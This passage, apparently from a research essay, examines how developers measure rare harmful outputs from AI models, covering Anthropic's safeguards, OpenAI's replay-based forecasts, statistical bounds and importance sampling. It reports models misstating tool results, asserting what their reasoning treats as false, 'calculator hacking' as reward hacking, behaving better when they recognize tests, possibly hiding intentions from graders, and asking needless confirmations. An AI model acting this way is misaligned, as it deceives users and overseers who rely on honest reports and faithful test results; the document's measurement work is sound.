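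The filters made the model less useful for some legitimate work. paddo (2026), in the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model under two names. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, which had interfered with unrelated tasks.

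This comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well for a deployed system, because the model is the same with and without them. Normally a new filter arrives with a new model, and their effects can't be separated. The gap here shows how much the safeguards reduce the system's usefulness for one kind of work, a loss that an average refusal rate over all traffic could hide.

These safeguards pass blocked requests to a fallback model instead of simply refusing them. paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A developer who replaces resampling with a second model therefore also has to count that model's failures in the residual rate.

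Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Amodei disclosed in November, delayed some launches. In a statement that Johnson quotes, Amodei explains that the company's misuse filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company separately delayed training its next model by six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

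The quoted statement gives no number for the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far the filters fell short. It does show that the target changes. If a new model's harmful answers would do ten times as much damage as the old one's, the filter has to miss a tenth as many to keep the expected damage the same. A loop that only halves failures between releases would leave the expected damage five times as high.

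### Replaying real conversations

Anthropic's record mostly covers deliberate attacks. For ordinary use, the best public evidence is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to forecast, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave.

Before each new model's release, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real replies and compared the rates of misbehavior. Across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, including about 700,000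 with GPT-5.4.

A developer could use these replays as the first step of the loop. They produce failures from ordinary conversations, which Redwood's attacks didn't, and no user has to receive a harmful answer first. Models can often recognize artificial tests, and a model that behaves better when it recognizes one will fail less often in tests than in use. Replays avoid this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 99–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays.

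The team's sample of ChatGPT conversations leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want help with something harmful may well prefer to use Temporary Chats or opt out of sharing their data, in which case the measured rates are too low.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of its forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate. The table gives six examples for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

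| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

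OpenAI had previously relied on a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared the two methods on 13 cases in which the rate of some harmful content changed by at least half from one release to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in seven, about as many as random guessing would. In this comparison, a test set built from old failures was a poor guide to the overall rate, even though such a set, like Sangfor's regression tests, is the obvious way to check each new round of the loop.

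Replays had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate stays where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replays were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the test that Williams and colleagues had planned found no overall advantage. Replays were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

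The team registered its forecasts publicly before the release, which makes them more trustworthy than forecasts written up afterwards. After GPT-5.4 came out, the team improved the replays and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. It disclosed a copying error that had made its method look better than it was, and the figures here are corrected.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classifies this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that scores well in training but isn't what the developers wanted. The deception is minor, but it is the best-documented case of a new failure mode that appeared with an update.

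Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest that OpenAI measured for any misaligned behavior in the study. Nobody was looking for it beforehand, but the team later ran an automated search over replays of GPT-5.1 and found it, so the search would have caught the problem before release. Williams and colleagues consider this evidence encouraging but limited, because calculator hacking was fairly common and the search might have missed a rarer behavior.

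The rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2, but it more than tripled to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. That was 21 times the forecast from the replays, which was a further drop to 1.7. The rate of lying about tool results also roughly tripled between the two models, but the forecast for that was almost exactly right.

The researchers attribute most of the error to the replays themselves. To separate the causes, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the replays had matched real use, the rates in the two should have agreed, but they were far apart for the categories with the largest errors. The team suspects the main reason was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference it has since corrected. Tools such as a web browser are harder to reproduce because their results depend on things outside the conversation.

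If a developer relied on replays to find failures and retrain, an error like this would undermine the retraining as well as the forecast. At 1.7 cases per 100,000, calculator hacking would look nearly solved, and the replays would supply few examples to retrain on. The developer would find out that it had come back only by measuring real use.

### Rates across four releases

In the same study, Williams and colleagues also collected the rates of nine kinds of harmful content in four successive OpenAI models, though for another purpose. These rates are again per 100,000 replies in real use.

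| Harmful content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
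| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Six of the nine rates were higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5, and only the rates of help with non-violent crime and self-harm fell with every update. Help with non-violent crime fell the most overall, by 63% over three updates, or about 28% per update. If that pace continued, the rate would reach 1 in a million after another 14 updates.

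OpenAI changed far more than its safety training between releases, and these updates weren't rounds of retraining a filter on missed outputs, so the figures don't show that such retraining fails. They also don't separate mild cases from severe ones, so the worst content could have become rarer while the totals rose. But they do show that rates in a deployed product don't fall automatically as its developer gains experience.

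Grading errors may also account for part of the lower rates. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 50,000, that would add 2 cases per 100,000, more than half of GPT-5.4's self-harm rate. The researchers had validated their graders for earlier safety reports but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the model

Williams and colleagues tracked rates weekly within each deployment and found that they also changed while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Only the largest changes between models clearly exceeded this variation. Some of the variation came from OpenAI's updates to its standing instructions for the model, and some presumably came from users, who ask about different things when school starts or an election approaches.

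If harmful outputs fall by 30% the week after a developer retrains a filter, the developer can't tell without a control group whether the filter improved or the requests changed. A change in requests can have a large effect. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer two sets of conversations, one from its own deployment and one from GPT-5.2's, the largest difference in any category was about 2.5-fold. This is larger than the twofold change expected from a retraining round that halves harmful outputs.

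A developer can easily create a control group for a filter by storing a sample of outputs, running the old and new filters on all of them, and having people label the ones on which the two disagree. Because both filters run on the same outputs, a change in requests can't explain the difference between their results. The result applies only to the period the sample came from, so later rounds would need a fresh sample.

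Outsiders can make a rougher version of this comparison with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time. Refusal rates for Cunningham and colleagues' filters also differed between WildChat and live traffic. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the first two versions refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. Old public conversations seem good enough for a rough estimate but too crude to detect a modest improvement from one round to the next.

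### Agents and the rarest failures

Replays are hardest for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. An unreleased agent working on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the systems' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real session and an imitation and had to pick the real one.

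The basic imitation fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to the network, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, so the judge did no better than chance. Replays of GPT-5.4 then gave misbehavior rates close to the real ones. GPT-5.5, tested in the same way before its release, misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

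OpenAI has also run something like the full loop on an agent. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, the company paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests made it safer in real use. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from its account how much the tests contributed.

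None of these methods measures failure rates as low as those that matter most for catastrophic harm. OpenAI doesn't expect replays to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and the grader would still have to recognize it.

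## How many clean samples a low rate requires

A developer who grades a batch of delivered outputs and finds nothing harmful knows that the residual rate is probably low. How low depends on the size of the batch. If each output is harmful with probability r, independently of the others, then n outputs include no harmful ones with probability (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that a clean batch leaves plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%:

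(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.00. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such batches would be clean, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. The table also shows the cost of labelling at the prices Hakimi and colleagues paid for short comments.

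| Rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Labelled by GPT-5.2 | Labelled by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3 | $250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300 | $25,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 30 million | $30,000 | $2.5 million |

A filter that just meets its target will almost certainly fail this test. Even if its true rate is half the target, it has a 78% chance of letting through at least one harmful output. For a 90% chance of a clean batch, the filter's true rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. The test can allow some failures if the developer grades more outputs. Ruling out a rate of r takes about 4.7/r outputs if one of them is harmful, and about 17/r if ten are.

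Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than showing that it is below a given level. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million samples, compared with 300,000 to rule out a rate that high using the rule of three.

### Telling whether a round helped

Suppose that retraining halves the rate from r to r/2, and the developer grades n outputs from each version. The expected numbers of failures are nr and nr/2, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(1.5nr). For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the improvement 80% of the time, the expected difference must be 2.8 standard deviations:

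nr/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5nr), which gives n ≈ 47/r

Detecting a halving from 1 in 36,000, roughly the rate of Redwood's baseline filter, takes 1.7 million outputs per version, 17 times as many as the team labelled. Each time the rate halves, detecting the next halving takes twice as many outputs. Detecting a 10% reduction takes about 1,500/r outputs per version, where r is the starting rate, or 54 million at 1 in 36,000.

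Running both filters on the same drafts reduces these numbers. If retraining fixes some failures and adds none, the new filter will be right every time the two disagree about a harmful draft. If the filters were equally good, six disagreements would all favor the same one only about 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of seeing six disagreements, the developer needs about 16/r drafts, or 570,000 in Redwood's case. If retraining also introduces failures, the developer needs more drafts.

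### Why real tests prove less

The formula assumes that the samples are independent. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 always leads to a harmful output and the others never do. If a developer draws 100 outputs for each of 3,000 prompts, there is a 74% chance that none of the prompts is a bad one and all 300,000 outputs are clean. If the 300,000 samples were independent, at least one would almost certainly be harmful. For failures like these, n is therefore the number of prompts.

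Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster in this way. They varied the names and numbers in school math problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In two other problems, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of other models' errors. The clustering grew stronger when the researchers had a model answer many times and took the majority answer, because voting removes random errors but not systematic ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the confidence bound itself.

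A clean sample also sets an upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs only for the kind of inputs it came from. If 1% of traffic uses a feature that the test leaves out, and 1 in 1,000 of the resulting outputs is harmful, that adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate, and no amount of testing on the other 99% will reveal it. Williams and colleagues warn that earlier conversations may not match how people use a more capable model.

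Reusing a test set makes results look better than they are. If a developer retrains a filter on the failures a test set revealed and then reruns the same test, a clean result may show only that the filter has learned those examples.

Fresh outputs solve that problem, but a developer who keeps testing until a batch comes out clean can still pass by luck. Suppose the rate stays at 1 in 100,000 through twenty rounds of retraining. After each round, the developer grades 300,000 fresh outputs, planning to stop at the first clean batch. Each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of getting at least one clean batch in twenty rounds is 64%. The developer can keep the overall chance of a lucky pass to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among all the planned tests. With twenty tests, each needs about 6/r outputs instead of 3/r.

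### Old test results after retraining

Retraining produces a different filter, so strictly speaking, the count of clean samples starts again from zero. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues consider this rule arguably too harsh, since small changes rarely ruin a system. But the malware detectors that Ghiani and colleagues studied newly missed 1–3% of malware after an update, on average. The same change in a filter that previously missed 1 harmful output in 1,000 would make it miss roughly 10 to 30 times as many.

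To use the old filter's results as evidence about the new one, a developer has to assume that the new filter is probably no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much confidence in the new system this assumption justifies. In one example, an engineer is 99% sure that the old system fails in less than 1 use in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The table shows the highest expected failure rate for the new system consistent with those beliefs.

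| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A short test removes most of the doubt that the change introduced. But further tests can't bring the worst-case failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because the engineer's beliefs allow that both systems fail at almost exactly that rate. A developer who wants to claim a lower rate after every round therefore needs more than the old results and an assumption that the change did no harm.

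Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to start with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one and then update them with the new tests, even if the new system is certainly no worse. The change may have turned a frequent failure, which testing would quickly expose, into a rarer one that can go undetected. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the new system passes 10,000 tests. Reusing the old beliefs gives an expected rate of about 1 in 12,000, but in the worst case it is about 1 in 7,200.

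More evidence about the old situation can even make a claim about the new one harder to support. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven without a fatality in one city and is about to move to another, where conditions are probably no more dangerous. As fatality-free miles add up in the first city, the car at first needs fewer test miles in the second, but eventually it needs more. This is because a very long clean record suggests that the car is extremely safe in the first city, while the company's stated beliefs still allow for it to be much less safe in the second.

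### Grading errors at low rates

These calculations also assume a perfect grader. A real grader has a sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and a specificity, the share of harmless outputs it passes. The rate it reports is

observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose r is 1 in 100,000 and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Out of a million outputs, the grader flags 9 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags are false. The observed rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. Even if the filter were perfect, the grader would flag about 300 outputs in a test of 300,000, so the developer would never see a clean batch.

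Subtracting the expected number of false flags helps only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. If the developer assumes 99.9% but the true figure is 99.89%, there will be 100 more false flags per million outputs than expected, which is more than ten times the number of real ones.

Rechecking the flags is much better, and one person could read 300 of them in a day. But if that person wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags, a million outputs still yield about 10 outputs wrongly counted as failures alongside the 9 real ones. Several people should therefore check each flag independently.

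Rechecking flagged outputs can't recover the harmful outputs that the grader missed. A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity can correct for these misses. If there are no confirmed failures, r is probably below 3/(n × sensitivity). With a grader that catches 65% of harmful outputs, like the Claude Haiku model that labelled news comments, the developer would need about 460,000 outputs with no confirmed failures to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000.

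The grader's sensitivity is hard to measure. In the example with 90% sensitivity, only about 1 in a million of the outputs the grader passes is harmful, so people would have to read about a million of them to find one. The developer can instead mix known harmful outputs into the test and count how many the grader flags. But harmful outputs that have already passed a filter are probably harder to recognize than ordinary ones, especially if the grader and filter are similar models. Sensitivity can also change between versions of the generator. OpenAI's graders read a model's private reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception could then fall because the grader was missing more of it.

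### The limits of testing critical software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

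Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target failure rate sooner. They took failure records from six programs and assumed that each fix would keep reducing the failure rate by the same proportion. On that assumption, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

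Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how confident an observer should be after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten million clean outputs, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next ten million. To lower that chance to 1%, the test has to be 99 times as large as the deployment, or 990 million outputs. The rule of three gives about 3 billion. By either estimate, a developer who wants to be nearly sure of no failures has to test far more outputs than the system will ever deliver.

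Filters can be tested faster than flight computers. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and engineers can test ten a second, testing to the same standard takes 16 days. A developer can also run a filter on stored outputs using many computers at once. But a popular chatbot delivers so many outputs that the acceptable failure rate per output may be extremely low.

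Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. The main doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is correct. For a harm filter, the oracle is the grader. Many developers could afford $30,000 for 30 million labels to test for a rate of 1 in ten million, but few could show that their grader was good enough for the result to mean much. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although other engineers often cite them for one. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

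### Adding other evidence to the tests

The other evidence has to be very strong to make up for a small test. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the example of a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raises the estimate by only about four percentage points.

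A good track record gives only limited assurance that the next round will succeed. If a method has met its target in all n past attempts, and nobody had a prior opinion of the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful rounds of retraining, the sixth would still have a 1 in 7 chance of missing the target.

Salako and colleagues give a more encouraging example. An engineer who is already 90% sure that a system fails less than once in ten billion uses needs 75.5 million clean runs to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 100 million. Without that prior belief, the engineer would need 300 million clean runs, by the rule of three. The smaller number depends on having good reason, before the test, to believe that the failure rate is below a limit a hundred times lower than the one being tested.

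For a simple program, that reason may be an argument that the code has no faults. Littlewood and colleagues repeated their calculation for an engineer who also thinks the old system has a 50% chance of being perfect. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case failure rate for the new system was about 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and more tests would keep lowering it. A developer whose filter has missed harmful outputs in every earlier round has no grounds for this belief.

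Safety rules reflect these difficulties. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognizes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never let engineers assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

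### OpenAI's threshold for new misbehavior

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in real use, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that any new type of misalignment would occur in less than about 0.003% of cases. They then audited about 700,000 conversations and found no new type.

With 700,000 clean samples, the rule of three would exclude rates above 1 in 233,000. The researchers' threshold was 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%), almost seven times as high, because they made more cautious assumptions. They assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%. A type has to appear 20 times on average to have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 1 in 35,000.

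Even if all these assumptions hold, ten new types could each occur just below the threshold and together affect about 1 case in 3,500. The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every type that appears ten times or more, but the audit's sensitivity is again unknown.

OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. With a perfect grader, ruling out a failure that rare would take 30 million clean conversations. Under the audit's assumptions, it would take 200 million, nearly 300 times as many as the researchers had. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which could considerably reduce the number needed.

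### Random samples and attackers

No number of random samples can rule out failures that a determined attacker might find, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose a filter accepts every request that ends in one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings of that length, so a test could include every message that ChatGPT has ever received and still almost certainly miss that string.

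## Estimating rates too low to sample directly

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in ten million by direct sampling takes 30 million outputs without a single failure, and nearly all of the work goes into checking harmless outputs. Fields such as finance and manufacturing have long had ways to estimate the probability of rare events from far fewer samples, and researchers have been adapting them to language models since 2024. Every one of these methods depends on an assumption about failures that nobody has seen yet.

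### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal, a second source that produces failures more often than the generator does, and then corrects for the difference. Each output x gets the weight g(x)/q(x), where g(x) is the probability that the generator writes it and q(x) is the probability that the proposal does. The estimated failure rate from N outputs is

(1/N) × Σ h(x) × g(x)/q(x)

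where h(x) is 1 if the grader calls x harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the generator's true failure rate on some prompt is 1 in 100,000, and the proposal makes every harmful output 10,000 times as likely, so that it fails 1 time in 10. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000. About 100 of 1,000 draws from the proposal are harmful, so the weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 11 million outputs to be as precise.

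The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the generator can, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose the generator has two failure modes, each with a probability of 5 in a million, and the proposal raises the first to 10% but lowers the second to 1 in a million. A developer who draws 1,000 outputs sees about 100 failures from the first mode and, in 999 runs out of 1,000, none from the second. The estimate is then about 5 in a million, half the true rate. In the remaining run, one output with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 1 in 200, which is 500 times too high. These errors average out over many thousands of runs, but a developer normally does only one.

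Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the variance of the estimate as

(μ²/N) × [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

where μ is the true failure rate, s is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and D measures how unevenly the proposal boosts different failures. In the example with one boost for every failure, D is zero. In the example with two modes, D is about 25,000, and the standard error is about 16 times the true rate. The developer can't see this, because all the failures in a typical run have the same small weight. Yang and colleagues ran a similar toy example in which most batches missed the neglected failures and so severely underestimated D. They conclude that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

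### From tiny models to billion-to-one events

Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, introduced this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would pick a particular token as their first choice on each of eight kinds of random prompt. They found the true rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion prompts, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

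Two importance sampling methods, which searched for prompts that triggered the token, gave the best estimates. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity without finding such a prompt. The better of these split each internal state into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so 65,536 runs gave 4.3 billion combinations. It did worse than importance sampling but better than direct sampling.

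Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely an output is even when they can't find a prompt that triggers it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on the same kind of small model, reports that importance sampling often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The method that assumed independence avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally, but the overestimating method could score better when underestimates counted much more.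 A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer an estimate that errs high, but such an estimate would be less useful for telling whether a round of retraining had halved the rate.

Yang and colleagues have since estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion on GPT-2 Small and Google's 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained a copy of each model to produce a chosen event more often and used that copy as the proposal. For events rarer than 1 in ten million in their main test, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. With only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error across runs averaged a factor of about 16.

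The researchers could check such low rates because the main test asked whether one particular token appeared anywhere in the output. A language model assigns a probability to every token at each step, so they could add up the probabilities of the target token first appearing at each step without waiting for it to appear. A developer can't do this for harm, which depends on what the whole answer means. Measuring a rate of 1 in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion outputs.

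### Asking a safety-trained model 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers. They first sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They tested each model with greedy decoding, in which it always chooses the most probable next token, and with ordinary random sampling, in which it answered each request 10,000 times.

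| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If 10,000 people each send a chatbot the same request once, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is the same as if one attacker sent it 10,000 times.

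Random grading errors probably don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's failures. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers was false, the same error rate would make only about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests appear to fail, far fewer than the 74% that did.

Angell and colleagues used as the proposal an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often but otherwise stayed close to the original. They chose its settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models invented facts or agreed excessively with the user, and it helped most when these behaviors were rare.

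The comparison left out every request for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, which for Olmo was 82% of them. It therefore supports the method's estimates down to about 1 in 10,000, but not its much lower ones, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The method estimates how often the grader would flag the model's answers, rightly or wrongly, so that figure can be correct only if the grader wrongly flags fewer than 5 in a trillion harmless answers to that request. It seems more likely that the proposal never produced the harmless answers that the grader would wrongly flag. The estimate also leaves out harmful answers that the grader doesn't recognize, however often the proposal produces them.

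The estimates also varied greatly with the wording of a request. The researchers had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users chose equally among the 26 wordings, the worst one alone would raise the average to at least 0.7%. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly. A precise estimate for one prompt therefore reveals little about the residual rate, which is an average over all the ways people ask.

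### Learning where failures are

Kim and colleagues estimate failure rates over many prompts instead of many answers to one prompt. They use the cross-entropy method, which builds the proposal step by step from the failures it finds. In their school math problems, each name and number fills a slot that can take many values. The method works as follows:

1. Draw problems with every value equally likely, have the model solve them, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
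2. For each slot, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, weighting each failure by its original probability divided by its current one. This keeps a value from gaining just because the last step sampled it heavily.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward these shares, and repeat for ten steps.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that 10%, 30% or 50% of the final samples come from there.

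The mixing limits how much worse the method can be than direct sampling. If 10% of samples come from the original distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10, so the method needs at most about ten times as many samples as direct sampling. But a failure that the learned proposal overlooks still turns up only a tenth as often as in direct sampling.

The savings ranged from none to 156-fold. The largest came on a problem about the area of a fruit field, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Savings on that problem grew with the number of votes per majority answer, from almost nothing with 4 votes to 2.75-fold with 8 and 156-fold with 16. On another problem, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were more spread out, the method saved nothing even with 16 votes.

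The method relies on the assumption that a few slot values account for most failures. It also learns each slot separately, so it may work poorly for failures that need an unusual combination of values. Ordinary conversations, unlike math problems, don't have slots that a researcher can list in advance. A developer could use topics and languages as slots, but would first have to guess which features matter.

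### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. For example, the chance that an answer is extremely long is the chance that it is fairly long, times the chance that a fairly long answer is very long, times the chance that a very long answer is extremely long. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called RareTrap to measure how often random prompts make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly.

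The table shows one of their runs, which estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 6,000 tokens. Each stage used a sample of 1,000 prompts.

| Stage | Prompts | Length to reach | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 492 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | Variations on those that reached 492 | 1,022 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | Variations on those that reached 1,022 | 2,243 tokens | 10% |
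| 4 | Variations on those that reached 2,243 | 6,000 tokens | 23.3% |

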